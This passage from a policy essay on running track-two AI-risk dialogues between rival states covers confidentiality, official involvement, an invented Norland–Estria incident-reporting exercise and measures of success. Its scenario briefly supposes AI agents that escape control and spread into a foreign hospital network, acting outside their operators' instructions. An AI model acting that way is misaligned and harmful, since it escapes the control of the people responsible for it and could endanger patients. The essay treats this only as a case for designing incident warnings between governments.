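Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule, and most later dialogues seem to have kept remarks at least that private. Some organisers also delay publicity. Brookings and Tsinghua waited several years before publishing anything about their talks. The group that met in Thailand in 2024 asked DefenseScoop to hold its article until the meeting was over, to "protect the process".

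Practice varies much more on whether to name participants. Keeping names secret protects participants from attacks at home, but it makes the results less credible and deprives them of recognition. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only those who would benefit, and do not think names should be secret from governments. Some organisers keep the discussion private and publish everything else. A dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025 was off the record, yet the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates and their joint recommendations. By contrast, the summary of the China-Europe dialogue describes only the kinds of people who attended.

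The Chatham House Rule normally keeps participants' names private too, so a host who plans to publish a list of participants or attribute remarks should say so in the invitation. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host*, an account of a 2025 dialogue, names an American participant and outlines what he said about US export policy. He may well have agreed to this, but someone reading it before the next meeting might wonder what the hosts would publish about them.

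A published summary can show each country that experts in the other share its concerns, which may weaken the argument that caution is pointless because the rival will not reciprocate. But if everyone has to approve the text, participants will spend the end of the meeting negotiating its wording. The hosts can avoid this by writing the summary alone, as long as they separate what the group agreed on from what only some participants thought. Openness is sometimes safer than secrecy. Paul Berg, the main organiser of the Asilomar conference, believed that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could describe the meeting as scientists secretly deciding for everyone else.

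### The link to officials

An organiser can brief officials before and after each meeting, invite them to observe, or have them take part. Briefings are easy to arrange and let participants speak freely, but the officials hear everything second-hand. Tsinghua CISS can reach government officials easily because Chinese ministries commission research from it. An American think tank depends more on personal contacts, who may leave office after an election.

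Observers hear how the other side reacts and can correct a proposal that their ministry would never accept. The China-Europe group recommended inviting officials from defence, foreign policy and governance bodies as observers, to bring its work closer to policy needs. A meeting has more authority when officials take part, as they did in the Beijing dialogue that Xinhua covered in August 2026. But others may treat an official's tentative question as an offer. Nobody has compared the three methods, so an organiser has to choose based on these arguments.

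It is also hard to know which officials to approach. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows more about testing advanced models than most of the government, but it cannot decide whether a company may release one. Security agencies have more power but less of this expertise. China has many ministries with an interest in AI but no body with clear authority to assess the risks of advanced models.

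A briefing to technical staff alone may therefore produce understanding but no decision, and senior officials briefed alone may make a decision that nobody can carry out. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly want official delegations to pair senior people with technical experts. Organisers should also keep more than one contact in each government, because officials can leave suddenly. In April 2026 the White House forced out the new head of the American testing centre after four days.

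A small dialogue can change methods as it proceeds. It can start with briefings while participants are still working out what they disagree about, then bring in officials as the choices become more political.

### An invented example: which incidents to report

Suppose two rival states, Norland and Estria, have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents but have not decided what counts as one. The channel between the United States and China also began without a definition, but the rest of this example is invented. A university in a third country offers to host four two-day meetings over ten months, funded by two foundations.

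The subject is difficult, since disclosure of information was one of the areas where Siddiqui and his colleagues found only weak overlap. The rule could also define reportable incidents too broadly or too narrowly. Suppose Norland's companies record 400 incidents a year, of which four could harm Estria. A broad definition might produce 200 reports, including all four, and Estria's duty officers would soon stop reading them carefully. A narrow definition might produce only ten reports but miss one of the four.

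| Meeting | In the room | What may leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | From each side: three researchers, three company engineers, two former officials | Each side's definition and a list of cases, without names |
| 2. Scenarios | The same people, with two serving officials from each side observing | A draft rule and the cases that divided the two sides |
| 3. Options | The same people, with the officials now taking part in a personal capacity; the engineers leave after the first morning | An unsigned paper, for the two governments only |
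| 4. Official talks | Government delegations, with two outside experts from each side on call next door | Whatever the governments decide to publish |

Before the first meeting, the university tells both governments its plans, and each team writes two pages on what it considers an AI incident. The participants then go through 20 publicly known incidents and privately mark which ones they would want to hear about. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested a similar start for the real US-China talks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Under his approach, which he called "selective sharing", the two sides would start with limited information and build up gradually instead of negotiating detailed requirements at once.

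The Norlanders turn out to care about damage, while the Estrians care about any system that escapes control, however little harm it does. Finding this difference is a useful result. The meeting would have failed if neither team could state the other's definition in words the other accepted. If either government refuses a briefing afterwards, the university should pause the series, because that government would not receive the results.

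At the second meeting, mixed teams imagine that AI agents belonging to a company in one unnamed country have entered a hospital network in another. The company noticed three hours ago and does not know whether the agents are still spreading. The teams decide whether the company's government should call the other government. The facilitator then changes one fact at a time, so that the agents have stopped, the hospital is in the company's own country, or the other country's army has noticed and suspects an attack. The participants draft a rule based on which changes alter their answers. Under this rule, a state should report an incident if an AI system has acted outside its operators' instructions, the effects have crossed the border or soon could, and a warning would help the other state limit the damage or avoid mistaking the incident for an attack.

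The facilitator then puts the two national teams in separate rooms and asks each to apply the rule to the same ten new cases. If they reach the same answer in fewer than eight, the meeting has failed, because the teams have agreed on the rule's wording but not on its meaning. Teams that decided each case by tossing a coin would match on eight or more about 5 percent of the time.

The third meeting opens with the engineers, who explain that a company could probably say within a day that its agents had escaped, but might need a week to find out why. The participants therefore propose a short first warning and a fuller report later. The engineers then leave, because early knowledge of what governments might require is commercially valuable. The others discuss which office would send a warning and what it should leave out, such as details that would help someone repeat the attack. They write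 two or three versions of the rule, so that a government can reject one without rejecting the whole paper.

Chinese experts have raised similar questions about the real channel. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS called on the two governments to name the responsible departments and clarify which incidents require notification. His colleague Zhou Bo wanted clear conditions for making contact. The third meeting in the example fails if the officials cannot say who in their own government would approve a warning, or if the engineers think the deadline is impossible to meet.

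Officials take over after the third meeting, once both governments have told the university that they will use the paper as the basis for an official agenda. If only one government has done so, the fourth meeting should also be unofficial. Otherwise the delegations may arrive with different expectations, as the Americans and Chinese did in Geneva in 2024.

At the fourth meeting the governments negotiate, and the outside experts answer technical questions but do not see the draft. A good result would be a one-page rule with ten worked cases attached, a named office on each side, and an agreement to test the channel without notice. The meeting would clearly fail if Norland made its reports conditional on a trade concession, or if the final text left "serious incident" undefined. It could also fail less obviously, by defining the term so narrowly that neither state would ever have to report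 anything. Anyone can check for this by applying the published rule to the public incidents of the previous two years. If none qualifies, the definition is probably too narrow.

### Measures of success

Participants' praise for a meeting is weak evidence about relations between their countries, because people tend to call a meeting worthwhile after spending two days in interesting company. Xiao said in 2025 that the dialogue had built mutual understanding and trust among its experts. That could be true even though, as David Edelman told Brookings, the two governments still do not trust each other. An organiser therefore needs to measure what participants do afterwards.

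The organiser should track whether a government adopts a term or definition from the dialogue. This means recording the wording and its date, then searching for it in later laws, military manuals and official statements. Common phrases such as "human control" are weak evidence that the dialogue had an effect. In the example, it would be much stronger evidence if Estria's regulations repeated the condition about mistaking an incident for an attack. The organiser should also check whether officials apply the term to the same cases, since a ministry can borrow a phrase and change its meaning.

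Organisers can also measure whether participants use their contacts when something goes wrong. Each year they can ask participants how often they called someone on the other side about an unexpected event, how quickly they got an answer, and whether the answer proved correct. Unannounced drills can test official channels, but they only show that the channels are staffed. An article in China-US Focus doubted the value of an AI incident hotline because earlier crisis lines between China and the United States had worked badly. When China's military refused the American call in 2023, the reason was not faulty equipment. An answered call about a small but embarrassing incident would be better evidence that a channel works than ten successful drills.

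Organisers can also test whether participants have learned to predict the other side. Suppose that before the first meeting they ask the Norlanders how likely Estria is to publish its own rules on AI incidents within a year. The average answer is 30 percent. After the last meeting it is 70 percent, and Estria then publishes the rules. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the Norlanders improve from 0.49 to 0.09.

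Some of this improvement may come from reading the news, so the organiser should put the same question to similar experts who did not attend. If their forecast rises from 30 to 50 percent, their score improves to 0.25 without any dialogue, and only the remaining difference of 0.16 could be due to the meetings. A good result on one question could easily be luck, so the organiser would need twenty or more questions, including some about events that did not happen. With this method, a dialogue that makes people more pessimistic also scores well if their pessimism proves correct.

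These measures work best if the organiser chooses them, and a date for deciding whether to continue, before the first meeting. Hass's account of sudden progress after fruitless rounds is a good reason for patience, but it could also justify continuing any dialogue forever. If after three years a series has produced no adopted terms, no calls between participants and no forecasts better than outsiders could make, it should probably close.
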